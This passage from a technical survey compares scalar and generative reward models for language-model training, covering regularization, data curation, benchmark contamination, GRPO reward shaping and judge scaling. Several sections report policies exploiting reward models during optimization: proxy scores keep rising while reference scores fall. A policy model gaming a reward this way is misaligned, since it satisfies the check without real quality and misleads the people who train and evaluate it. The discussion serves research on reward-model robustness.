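Researchers trained most of the scalar models described so far with standard settings, as baselines for new generative methods. Mahan and colleagues' Bradley-Terry model, which fell below chance on unfamiliar problems, is the extreme case. Other groups have focused on improving scalar models, mainly by using better preference data and a loss that protects what the base model learned in pretraining.

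### Keeping the text-prediction loss

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, start from a problem with the new, random output layer: training it can distort the hidden vectors that the network learned in pretraining. They therefore keep the language-modelling head next to the scalar head. Both heads read the same hidden vectors, and training minimizes

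loss = (1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text loss

text loss = −log σ(β log π(chosen | x))

Here π(chosen | x) is the probability that the language-modelling head gives to the whole chosen answer, and α and β are constants. Despite the sigmoid, the text loss is almost equal to β times the ordinary text-prediction loss when the answer is long, because a long answer has a tiny probability. Such an answer might have a log-probability of −60. If β is 0.1, the text loss is then 6.002, and β times the ordinary loss is 6.

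The idea comes from an adversarial argument. Suppose the reward model has to do well against a policy that looks for high-scoring answers:

minimize over r: Bradley-Terry loss + γ × max over π of [average reward − β × distance of π from the base model]

The inner maximum has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Substituting it turns the problem into the Bradley-Terry loss plus a text loss and a DPO loss. In the derivation, the reward fully determines the policy, but Yang and colleagues give the policy its own head, which shares only the hidden vectors with the reward head. The derivation therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works. They tried the text and DPO terms separately, and the text term worked better with little training data.

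They call the result a Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). Other researchers use GRM to mean "generative reward model", so the abbreviation can refer to either type on a leaderboard. For example, GRM-llama3-8B is a scalar model, while DeepSeek-GRM-27B is generative.

The table compares plain and regularized scalar models trained on Unified-Feedback, the collection that *GRAM* also used. MT-Bench here is a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. A dash marks a result missing from the main comparison.

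| Base model | Training pairs | Loss | Held-back data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 40,000 | Plain | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| 2B | 40,000 | Regularized | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| 2B | 400,000 | Plain | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| 2B | 400,000 | Regularized | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 70.8 |
| 7B | 40,000 | Plain | – | – | – | 68.2 |
| 7B | 40,000 | Regularized | – | – | – | 78.4 |
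| 7B | 400,000 | Plain | – | – | – | 76.3 |
| 7B | 400,000 | Regularized | – | – | – | 77.6 |

With 40,000 pairs, the regularized 2B model beat the plain 2B model trained on 400,000 on both HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, and the regularized 7B model did the same on RewardBench. Regularization cut the number of labels needed to reach those accuracies by more than a factor of 10, as large a saving as many of those claimed for generative models. On held-out data, the plain model trained on 400,000 pairs was still slightly more accurate.

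So a scalar model can get much of its improvement on unfamiliar data from the base model's existing knowledge, as generative judges seem to. But regularization doesn't help reliably. The regularized baseline in *GRAM* improved at 8B and got worse at 3B. Freezing the base network also preserves its knowledge, but the frozen 2B model reached only about 64% on held-back data with either number of training pairs. The hidden vectors have to change somewhat for the model to learn preferences.

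Yang and colleagues also tested a scalar model with label smoothing, the baseline missing from *GRAM*. Label smoothing changed RewardBench scores by −3.4 to +3.9 points, depending on the base model and the amount of data.

The RewardBench gains call for some caution. About half of the 10-point gain for the 7B model trained on 40,000 pairs comes from the Reasoning category. In that category, the plain model scored 57.9%, the regularized model 78.6%, a model with label smoothing 79.7%, and a model with an extra margin in the loss 43.6%. Such small changes in the loss seem unlikely to alter a model's ability to judge code and maths by 36 points. More likely, the models learn different shortcuts.

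Dong and colleagues' 8B scalar model scored 84.7 on RewardBench, and their pairwise judge, which reads both answers, scored 87.1. Yang and colleagues added regularization to a scalar model with the same base model and training data and scored 87.0, removing almost all of the judge's lead. The improvement may not extend far beyond RewardBench. A related 8B model from Yang's group scores 86.2 there but averages 67.6 over seven benchmarks, against 67.5 for Dong and colleagues' scalar model.

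### Better data for the same loss

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the plain Bradley-Terry loss and focused on the training data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, selected 26 million, and trained scalar models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the selected pairs.

The first stage of selection covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Human annotators labelled some of them under a strict protocol. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. A group of language models labelled other pairs after reading similar ones that people had already labelled. A scalar model then trained on the machine labels and took a test on the human ones. For each test pair, the pipeline retrieved k similar unlabelled pairs for the next round:

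k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

where p is the probability that the model gave to the human choice. A pair with p = 0.3, which the model got wrong, brings in eight new pairs. One with p = 0.6 brings in four, and one with p = 0.95 brings in only one, so labelling effort goes where the model is weak.

The second stage used no annotators. It kept each remaining pair whose existing label matched the scalar model's prediction and used the language models to decide the rest. Another filter used a second scalar model, trained only on human-verified pairs.

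In an early version with 16 million pairs, quality mattered much more than quantity. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding curated pairs kept raising accuracy. An 8B model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70B parameters.

The way people labelled the pairs also made a large difference. Liu and colleagues gave the same annotators three comparable sets of pairs and trained a model on each. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score was 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer required, and 74.2 when they used the full protocol and its tools. A label count therefore means little unless we know how carefully people worked. In a separate test, labels from language models without human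 examples added only 0.1 points.

The next table compares the finished models with an earlier Skywork model and three generative judges. The best V2 model, the earlier Skywork model, and the 8B judge of Whitehouse and colleagues all started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Model | Training pairs | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
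| Earlier Skywork, Llama 8B | 80,000 | 93.1 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 26 million | 90.3 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 78.7 | 72.9 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 26 million | 93.7 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| V2, Llama 8B | 26 million | 96.4 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, 8B | 22,000 | 85.7 | 60.3 | 59.2 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, 70B | 22,000 | 93.3 | 66.3 | 72.9 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
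| GPT-4o, zero-shot | None | 86.7 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 59.8 |

Skywork V2 scores 21 points higher on PPE Correctness than the earlier Skywork model, with the same base model and kind of output. No change of output format in this literature has produced as large a gain on a broad benchmark with the data held fixed. The Llama model also scores 10 points higher on RM-Bench than the Qwen3 model of the same size. This gap is surprisingly large, and the reason for it is unclear.

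The table provides little evidence about which design learns more from each label, because the V2 models trained on over a thousand times as many pairs as Whitehouse and colleagues' judges. Machine judges also labelled or checked most of the 26 million pairs, so the scalar models learned partly from generative ones. Most other generative judges in Liu and colleagues' comparison have scores on only some of the benchmarks.

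JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to hard questions, and its scoring rule puts pairwise judges at a disadvantage. A judge must pick the correct answer when the pair is shown in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% for a scalar model. This probably explains part of why the 8B judge scored only 42.0%.

Strong reasoning models still did better on that benchmark. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 86.2%, compared with 80.0% for the V2 Llama model. The Llama model was 9 points ahead on knowledge questions but 14 behind on logical reasoning and 21 behind on code. It also led by 1.8 points in maths, which is one question out of 56.

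### RewardBench 2

The V2 Llama model ranks first in the RewardBench 2 ranking that Malik and colleagues published in 2025. They rank scalar and generative models together, and for each generative model they use whichever of two prompting methods works better, choosing among the four answers or rating each one separately.

| Model | Kind | Average | Factuality | Exact instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
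|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, 72B | Generative | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Zero-shot judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Zero-shot judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Malik and colleagues, 70B | Scalar | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |

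The exact-instruction items add a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u". Focus items include rejected answers that address a slightly different question. Ties items have several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. They test whether a model ranks all the correct answers above the wrong ones without strongly preferring one correct answer.

Gemini's 12-point lead in maths fits earlier evidence that written reasoning helps most where a judge can work out the answer. Its 18-point deficit on Focus shows that such a judge's performance can vary widely by category. The scalar model's strengths may partly reflect its training data. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, an earlier Skywork dataset helped scalar models most on Focus and Safety, while another dataset was better for factuality. Combining the two gave the best average for every base model.

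Those experiments are also relevant to overfitting. Developers usually train scalar models for a single pass over the data, but Malik and colleagues trained eight of their 18 best models for two. A second pass over the same pairs can apparently improve a plain scalar head, at least with some base models and datasets.

The general-purpose judges in this ranking are now old, and newer ones do better. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (RM-NLHF), Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 83.4% for GPT-5 on RewardBench 2, against 80.7% for INF-ORM-70B, the best of four scalar models. Their comparison omits Skywork V2. INF-ORM-70B scored 76.5 in Malik and colleagues' ranking, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

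### Human preferences for both designs

The *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset offers a closer comparison, because the researchers trained both kinds of reward model on its roughly 40,000 human-labelled items. Three to five people judged each item, and specialists judged those about science, code and languages other than English. The scalar models use a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that gives more weight to pairs where people strongly preferred one answer. The generative models write a critique and then a score. These are the results with one sample per judgment:

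| Training data | Kind | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Scalar | 75.4 | 84.5 | 69.3 | 90.4 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| English | Generative | 73.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 90.4 | 82.8 | 73.4 |
| Other languages | Scalar | 86.2 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 94.1 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| Other languages | Generative | 77.2 | 91.9 | 74.7 | 92.9 | 84.2 | 72.3 |
| All | Scalar | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
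| All | Generative | 73.7 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 90.6 | 82.7 | 75.1 |

On RM-Bench, the generative models lead only in maths and code. In chat, the scalar model trained on other languages is 9 points ahead of its generative counterpart. The design is probably not the only cause of the generative models' lead in maths and code, because they started from a different base model that had already learned to reason. The comparison doesn't include a scalar model built on that base, which would show how much of the lead comes from the base.

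Training on the English and other-language data together lowered the scalar model's overall RM-Bench score to 78.5, below its score with either part alone. The generative model's score fell much less. The two parts seem to produce different length preferences. When the rejected answer was longer than the chosen one, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8% for the scalar model trained on English and from 84.7% to 78.3% for the one trained on other languages. A single score may not combine these preferences well, whereas a model that writes a critique can apply different criteria to different prompts.

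*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that one generative judgment takes more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar score. Averaging 32 judgments raised the best RM-Bench score from 84.2 to 85.5 and the best JudgeBench score from 75.1 to 78.6, but took 32 times as much computation as a single judgment.

### One-token judges with stated criteria

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, used the written comments that people had made about the same prompts and answers. A language model extracted criteria from the comments, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". The researchers kept only criteria on which all the annotators broadly agreed, which left about 33,000 distinct labels from an initial 1.2 million. They then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to read a prompt, an answer and a criterion and to say "Yes" or "No". The reward is

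r(x, y, criterion) = log P("Yes") − log P("No")

Wang and colleagues call this a scalar reward model because it needs only one token of output. But it keeps the language-modelling head, so it is a single-token judge in the sense used here. PrincipleBench, their benchmark of 487 pairs, tests criteria such as clarity, relevance and lack of repetition.

| Model | Base | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
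|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry loss | Llama 70B | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| "Yes" judge, trained on helpfulness only | Llama 70B | 79.9 | 71.4 | – |
| "Yes" judge, many criteria, tested with accuracy only | Llama 70B | 81.9 | 70.9 | – |
| "Yes" judge, criterion matched to the test | Llama 70B | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Reasoning judge, criterion matched to the test | Qwen3 32B | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

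The "Yes" judge in the fourth row leads the scalar model by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench, but the researchers also help it by supplying the criterion that best describes what each category of test question measures. When they used accuracy as the criterion for every category, the JudgeBench lead shrank to 2.0 points. Comparing the scalar model with the judge trained only on helpfulness comes closest to isolating the effect of output format, and that judge led by 1.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.5 on JudgeBench.

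The data that Wang and colleagues describe as matched have the same prompts and answers, but the labels derived from comments contain more information than preferences do. A better scalar baseline was also available. On RM-Bench, the scalar model trained from the same base only on other languages scored 82.4, within 1.2 points of the "Yes" judge with the matched criterion.

The reasoning judge beats the "Yes" judge by 2.6 points on RM-Bench and 5.1 on JudgeBench, where the better response is usually the correct one, but trails it by 7.8 on PrincipleBench. On items about repetition, the "Yes" judge scored 100% and the reasoning judge 82.1%. Every reasoning judge tested scored lower on PrincipleBench than every one-token or scalar model. The researchers suspect that reasoning models give too much weight to correctness because developers train them heavily on maths and code. The different base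 model could also contribute, but these results give a user who cares about clarity or relevance little reason to choose a judge that writes out its reasoning.

### Model size and flawed critiques

In *RM-NLHF*, Wang and colleagues argue that generative models gain more from size than scalar ones. These are average accuracies over seven benchmarks:

| Model | 7B or 8B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
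| Untrained judge | 52.1 | 66.7 | – |
| *RM-R1* | 57.6 | 70.4 | – |
| RM-NLHF | 63.4 | 73.0 | – |
| Best scalar model | 68.7 | – | 71.8 |

The paper lists an average of 64.8 for the smaller RM-NLHF model, but its seven scores average 63.4. Among the smaller models, the scalar ones score highest. Scaling them from 8B to 70B adds only 3.1 points, whereas going from 7B to 32B adds almost 10 points for RM-NLHF and 13 for RM-R1.

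The scalar models are published checkpoints from other groups, and their training data don't appear to match the 164,000 pairs behind RM-NLHF. The 70B model and the best 8B model also come from different groups, so the 3.1-point difference mixes the effects of size and data. Liu and colleagues trained scalar models of increasing size on the same 26 million pairs, and the Qwen3 models' average over seven benchmarks rose steadily from 70.9 at 0.6B to 79.3 at 8B. Scalar models can therefore benefit from size, at least up to 8B.

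Most of the generative judges' gains from model size were also present before training. The untrained 32B judge scores 14.6 points higher than the untrained 7B judge, a larger gap than the one between the trained versions. So the head start described earlier grows with model size, but these results don't show that larger judges learn more from preference data.

Wang and colleagues mainly worry that a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In one example, a judge compares two explanations of the French Revolution, says both are factually correct, and prefers the first for its structure. The human critic also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors.

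Wang and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30% of correct verdicts from mainstream models come with flawed critiques. The figures for individual models vary more, with 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7B *RM-R1* judge. The measurement compares each critique with a human one, so it may count a sound critique as flawed if it raises a different valid point. In a check on 49 examples, their preferred version of this method agreed with their own labels on about 92%. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the problem is common enough to weaken the argument that generative judges are preferable because people can read their reasons.

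### Overlap and age

It is hard to guarantee that a benchmark is unfamiliar to a model trained on 26 million pairs from public sources. Liu and colleagues removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched the prompts and answers for shared runs as short as five words, and a language model that reviewed the matches found no remaining contamination. These checks are more careful than most in the field, but they can't rule out close paraphrases. They also don't make the sources unfamiliar, because the training data can still contain prompts that test the same skills, with answers by the same popular chatbots.

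The problem gets worse as a benchmark ages, because developers adjust their models to the tests they know. RewardBench dates from March 2024, and the best models now exceed 95% on it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also describes a formatting clue in RewardBench's maths items, in which correct solutions put the final answer in a box and wrong ones put it after the heading "# Answer".

Improvements on RewardBench often don't carry over to other benchmarks or to the chatbots trained with the models. For example, ArmoRM extends Dong and colleagues' scalar model with a head that scores several aspects of quality separately. ArmoRM scores 90.4 on RewardBench and the original scores 84.7, but their averages over seven benchmarks are nearly the same, at 67.4 for ArmoRM and 67.5 for the original. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar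 training data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, RewardBench scores correlate negatively with the quality of the chatbots trained with those models.

RewardBench 2 is a better test of Skywork V2 because most of its prompts were new and it came out too late for Liu and colleagues to use it while developing their data. Skywork V2 still finished first, which is the strongest evidence that a scalar model can do well on new prompts. Later models, however, may have adapted to the benchmark. Scores on it also predict practical usefulness fairly well. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on seven tasks, the correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87.

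### The pairwise discrepancy test

A 2026 test reached nearly the opposite result. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, look for cases where two reward models disagree most. They rewrote prompts from six public benchmarks, collected answers from a pool of 20 language models and had ten reward models score them. After rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, they computed for every pair of answers

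discrepancy = |[s_A(first) − s_A(second)] − [s_B(first) − s_B(second)]|

where s_A and s_B are the rescaled scores of the two reward models. For each of the 45 possible match-ups, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the ten pairs of answers with the largest discrepancy. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters agreed with Claude 91.6% of the time and came first. The V2 Llama model, first on RewardBench 2, came last with 24.9%.

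That figure doesn't mean the V2 model is wrong on three out of four ordinary questions. The ten models' agreement rates average almost exactly 50% because, on nearly every test item, two models disagree and one of them has to be wrong.

A model can also be more accurate overall and still lose a comparison based on the largest discrepancies between two models. Suppose a new model ranks 9,000 of 10,000 pairs correctly and an old one ranks 8,000 correctly. They might disagree on 1,400 pairs, with the new model right on 1,200 and wrong on 200. If the ten largest discrepancies are all among those 200, the new model is wrong on all ten.

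The rescaling also affects the result because one extreme score compresses the rest of a model's scores, so the selected pairs may depend mainly on the opponent's most extreme scores. With only about 90 items per model, small differences in rank mean little. The evaluation also uses Claude's judgments in place of human ones.

Still, all three V2 models finished in the bottom four, which is unlikely to be chance. I think they probably make few errors on typical pairs but sometimes severe ones on unusual answers. Standard benchmarks count a severe error the same as a slight one. The test included no generative judges, so it can't show whether they would avoid such errors.

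### Combining the two designs

Some of these projects already use both kinds of model. In the second stage of Skywork's data selection, the scalar model handles the easy cases, and language models evaluate only the labels that conflict with its scores. A similar division could work when choosing answers. If a written judgment takes 100 times as much compute as a scalar score, and only the 10% of pairs where the scalar model has the lowest confidence get one, the average pair takes 11 times the compute of a scalar score instead of 100 times. This only works if the scalar model has low confidence where it is wrong, and the discrepancy test gives some reason to doubt that.

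RM-NLHF uses a scalar model to train a generative judge. The judge's reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a correct one, plus a bonus if its critique matches a human critique with an F1 score above 0.5. For example, if the human critique makes two main points and the judge's critique makes three, one of which matches, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so there is no bonus. If two points match, F1 is 0.8 and the judge gets the bonus.

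Most preference data have no human critiques, so a scalar model learns to predict the bonus from the prompt, the answers and the judge's text. It keeps training alongside the judge, because a fixed version became less accurate as the judge's writing changed. Compared with rewarding only correct verdicts, the bonus raised the 7B judge's average from 61.6 to 63.4. The 7B judge is still about 5 points behind the best scalar model in the same comparison.

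## Answers that change during policy training

A reward model's accuracy on fixed answers may fall once a policy trains against it. After a few hundred training steps, the policy may write text unlike anything in the preference pairs, and RewardBench doesn't test for this change.

### Rare errors under selection

A reward model can be accurate on a benchmark and still fail in use. Suppose, for example, that one in 100 of the policy's answers contains a confident false claim, and that the reward model scores these answers above all others. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer, so the error lowers accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Best-of-n sampling, however, selects a flawed answer whenever one appears among the candidates, which happens for 1% of prompts with one candidate, 42% with 54 and 91% with 244.

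Researchers measure this selection pressure with the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the policy's ordinary output. For best-of-n sampling it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0 for one candidate, 3.0 for 54 and 4.5 for 244.

In *GRAM* (Wang et al.), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 244 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 user requests, and each reward model chose one. Two other models, a proxy and an oracle, then scored the chosen answers. The proxy had trained on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, the same source as the reward models' data. The oracle had trained on preferences from AlpacaFarm, which are closer to the test prompts. The scalar model's choices got high proxy scores but low oracle scores. Beyond a KL divergence of about 3, oracle scores fell for the baselines but not for the full *GRAM* model.

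The oracle is a learned scalar model with 8 billion parameters, so a fall in its scores shows that two learned models score the answers differently and may not reflect a loss of quality. Its scalar design at least gives generative models no obvious advantage. The proxy is also scalar and probably shares some errors with the scalar baseline, which would inflate that baseline's proxy score. The baselines also include single-token judges, so a generative output alone doesn't seem to prevent the decline.

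Wang and colleagues also trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The baselines' oracle scores began to fall early in training while their proxy scores kept rising. With the full *GRAM* model, both scores rose. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers to those of a much stronger chatbot. The second column corrects for GPT-4's preference for long answers.

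| Reward model, 8B | Win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before PPO) | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Scalar, regularized | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Single-token judge | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Single-token judge, label smoothing | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| Full *GRAM* | 12.6 | 11.1 |

With 805 prompts, the plain judge's lead of 1.4 points over the scalar model could be chance. The full model's lead is too large to be chance, but that model also had the extra training stage on unlabelled answers. The form of the reward may also matter. The generative rewards are relative to a reference answer, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this makes training more stable. A scalar model could provide the same kind of reward, σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference)), but they don't report testing this.

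Scalar models sometimes fail under optimization, but not always. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports PPO runs in which a plain scalar model's reference score rose slowly and then fell while its proxy score kept rising. With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the base and out-of-distribution data, however, neither the plain nor the regularized scalar model showed clear signs of being exploited this way.

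### From verdicts to rewards

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues compared the two designs more directly, although only the generative models learned from written rationales. They trained both kinds on the 40,500 labelled pairs of HelpSteer3, then used each model as the reward in GRPO training of a Llama-3.1-8B policy. The policy scored 27.4 on AlpacaEval 2 before GRPO training. These are the results for a policy that reasons before answering, on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-5 as the judge and on WildBench, which contains difficult requests from real users.

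| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | WildBench, 3B | MATH, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | WildBench, 8B | MATH, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 48.7 | 42.6 | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Verdict probability, after reasoning | 31.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Verdict probability, no reasoning | 32.4 | 51.7 | 43.0 | 35.1 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| Wins within the group | 36.4 | 55.6 | 45.6 | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
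| Wins against fixed answers | 35.8 | 56.8 | 46.4 | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |

The 3B generative model was much better than the scalar one at ranking pairs on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. But when the reward was its verdict probability after reasoning, the trained policy led by only 0.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. The policy trained with the 8B generative model led by 2.6 points there but was slightly behind on WildBench and MATH.

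The problem seems to be that the written reasoning usually settles the verdict before the judge outputs it, which pushes the probability close to 0 or 1. In a related model that rates answers one at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Suppose a judge gives four answers probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.02 of beating the reference. GRPO converts these into advantages of +0.59, +0.56, +0.59 and −1.73. The policy learns to avoid the fourth answer but learns almost nothing about which of the others is best.

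The remedy is to compare the answers with each other and use the number of wins as the reward. If four answers have three, two, one and zero wins, their advantages become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. When verdicts form a loop, the method samples several verdicts per pair and drops the ones with the least support. A second version, meant to save comparisons, compares each answer with a fixed set of answers written in advance. With eight answers and eight fixed ones, as in these experiments, it needs 64 comparisons instead of 28. It saves comparisons only when there are more than twice as many answers as fixed ones.

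Counting wins gave the 3B model an AlpacaEval 2 result 5 points higher than using the verdict probability. The extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because averaging verdict probabilities over the same number of queries gave only 30.1. Training with the 8B model took 13.2 hours with wins inside the group, 10.6 hours with fixed answers, and 8.2 hours with the scalar model.

A scalar model's scores can also be turned into ranks with almost no extra computation. Wang and colleagues didn't try this, so some of the 6-point lead over the scalar model may come from using ranks rather than from better judgments. *EnGRICH* also turns pairwise verdicts into ranks, through a double-elimination tournament, but it compares only generative models.

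### Accuracy on a benchmark and quality after training

Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 predict best-of-n results well. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align* that the same work found a weaker connection with reinforcement learning. In their own experiments, the 32B judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* and an untrained Qwen3-14B had nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks (88.5% and 87.9% on pairs from RewardBench 2, for instance). The researchers then used each as the reward model for the same Qwen3-8B policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average performance collapsed with the 32B judge and kept improving only with Qwen3-14B.

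Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check whether the reasoning behind each of the two judges' correct verdicts matched a reference explanation. On RewardBench 2, the reasoning did not match for 37% of the 32B judge's correct verdicts and 20% of Qwen3-14B's. Lai and colleagues then trained judges in two ways, rewarding either a correct verdict alone or a correct verdict with matching reasoning. The last column gives the policy's average over eight benchmarks, which was 53.9 before training.

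| Judge | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 82.7 | 24.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 89.2 | 25.9 | 57.6 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 89.8 | 21.7 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 87.9 | 20.1 | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 88.1 | 29.0 | 59.4 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 92.0 | 14.6 | 61.7 |

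Training the 8B judge on verdicts alone raised its accuracy by 6.5 points but slightly lowered the quality of the policy. Across all the judges, accuracy correlated with policy quality at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. Counting a verdict as correct only if its reasons also matched raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. These figures appear to rest on seven judges, and the one policy that collapsed could account for much of the difference. The stricter measure can't be used for scalar models, which give no reasons.

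### Creative writing with judges of different sizes

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies against single-token and reasoning judges of five sizes. Lile and Rafailov had also worked on Mahan and colleagues' paper, which reported large benchmark gains from written reasoning.

The study uses a fixed reference judge in place of human readers. The judge is a Qwen3-32B model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes counted as better. It gives its verdict without reasoning and agrees with 79% of held-out votes. The researchers used it to label about 22,000 other pairs, then trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. They trained the single-token judges with ordinary fine-tuning and the reasoning judges with GRPO.

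On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. Their accuracy depended largely on the training method. A 4B judge scored 60.0% untrained, 60.7% after STaR, 64.7% after learning to imitate a 32B model's reasoning, and 83.2% after GRPO. The small gain from STaR resembles Mahan and colleagues' result with STaR-SFT on general chat.

The GRPO recipe also gave a bonus for choosing the better story in both orders, but the bonus had almost no effect. It doubled the reward of every correct judgment in a group, and GRPO cancels the doubling when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the judgments in a group are correct, for example, each correct one has an advantage of +1 whether its reward is 1 or 2.

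The policies, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained by online DPO. At each step, the policy writes two new stories for a prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and training makes the preferred story more likely relative to the other. Conflicting verdicts cancel out, and the pair is dropped. The reference judge regularly compared stories from different runs and stages of training, and Raychev and colleagues converted its verdicts into Elo ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula:

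P(i beats j) = σ((Rᵢ − Rⱼ) / 174)

A 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons. The table shows how much higher the policy's best rating was with a single-token judge than with a reasoning judge of the same size.

| Policy | Judge | Single-token lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
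| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Policies trained with single-token judges were rated higher in seven of the eight settings. Their average lead across all eight was 126 points, and five of the leads are clearly above zero. The intervals reflect only uncertainty in the comparisons, not variation between training runs, and each setting has only one run per kind of judge.

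In a separate set of ratings, for a 4B policy trained with 4B judges, the policy peaked at 961 with the single-token judge and at 803 with the reasoning judge. After the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at step 320, that judge's rating of it kept rising, from 1,808 to 1,971 by step 460, but the reference's rating fell from 803 to 501. By the reference's standard, the earlier version would beat the later one about 85% of the time. With an untrained reasoning judge, the policy was rated 542 at step 460, so the judge's training had become a disadvantage by then.

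Larger policies peaked sooner with a 4B reasoning judge. The 8B policy peaked around step 130, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. More capable policies may find a judge's weaknesses faster, though the study doesn't establish the cause. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were bigger than the policy. For the 4B policy, a 14B single-token judge gave the highest peak, but among reasoning judges, the 8B did slightly better than the 14B.

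Training the judge for longer could also make the policy worse. In a separate test, a 4B reasoning judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 steps of GRPO and 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step judge was better.

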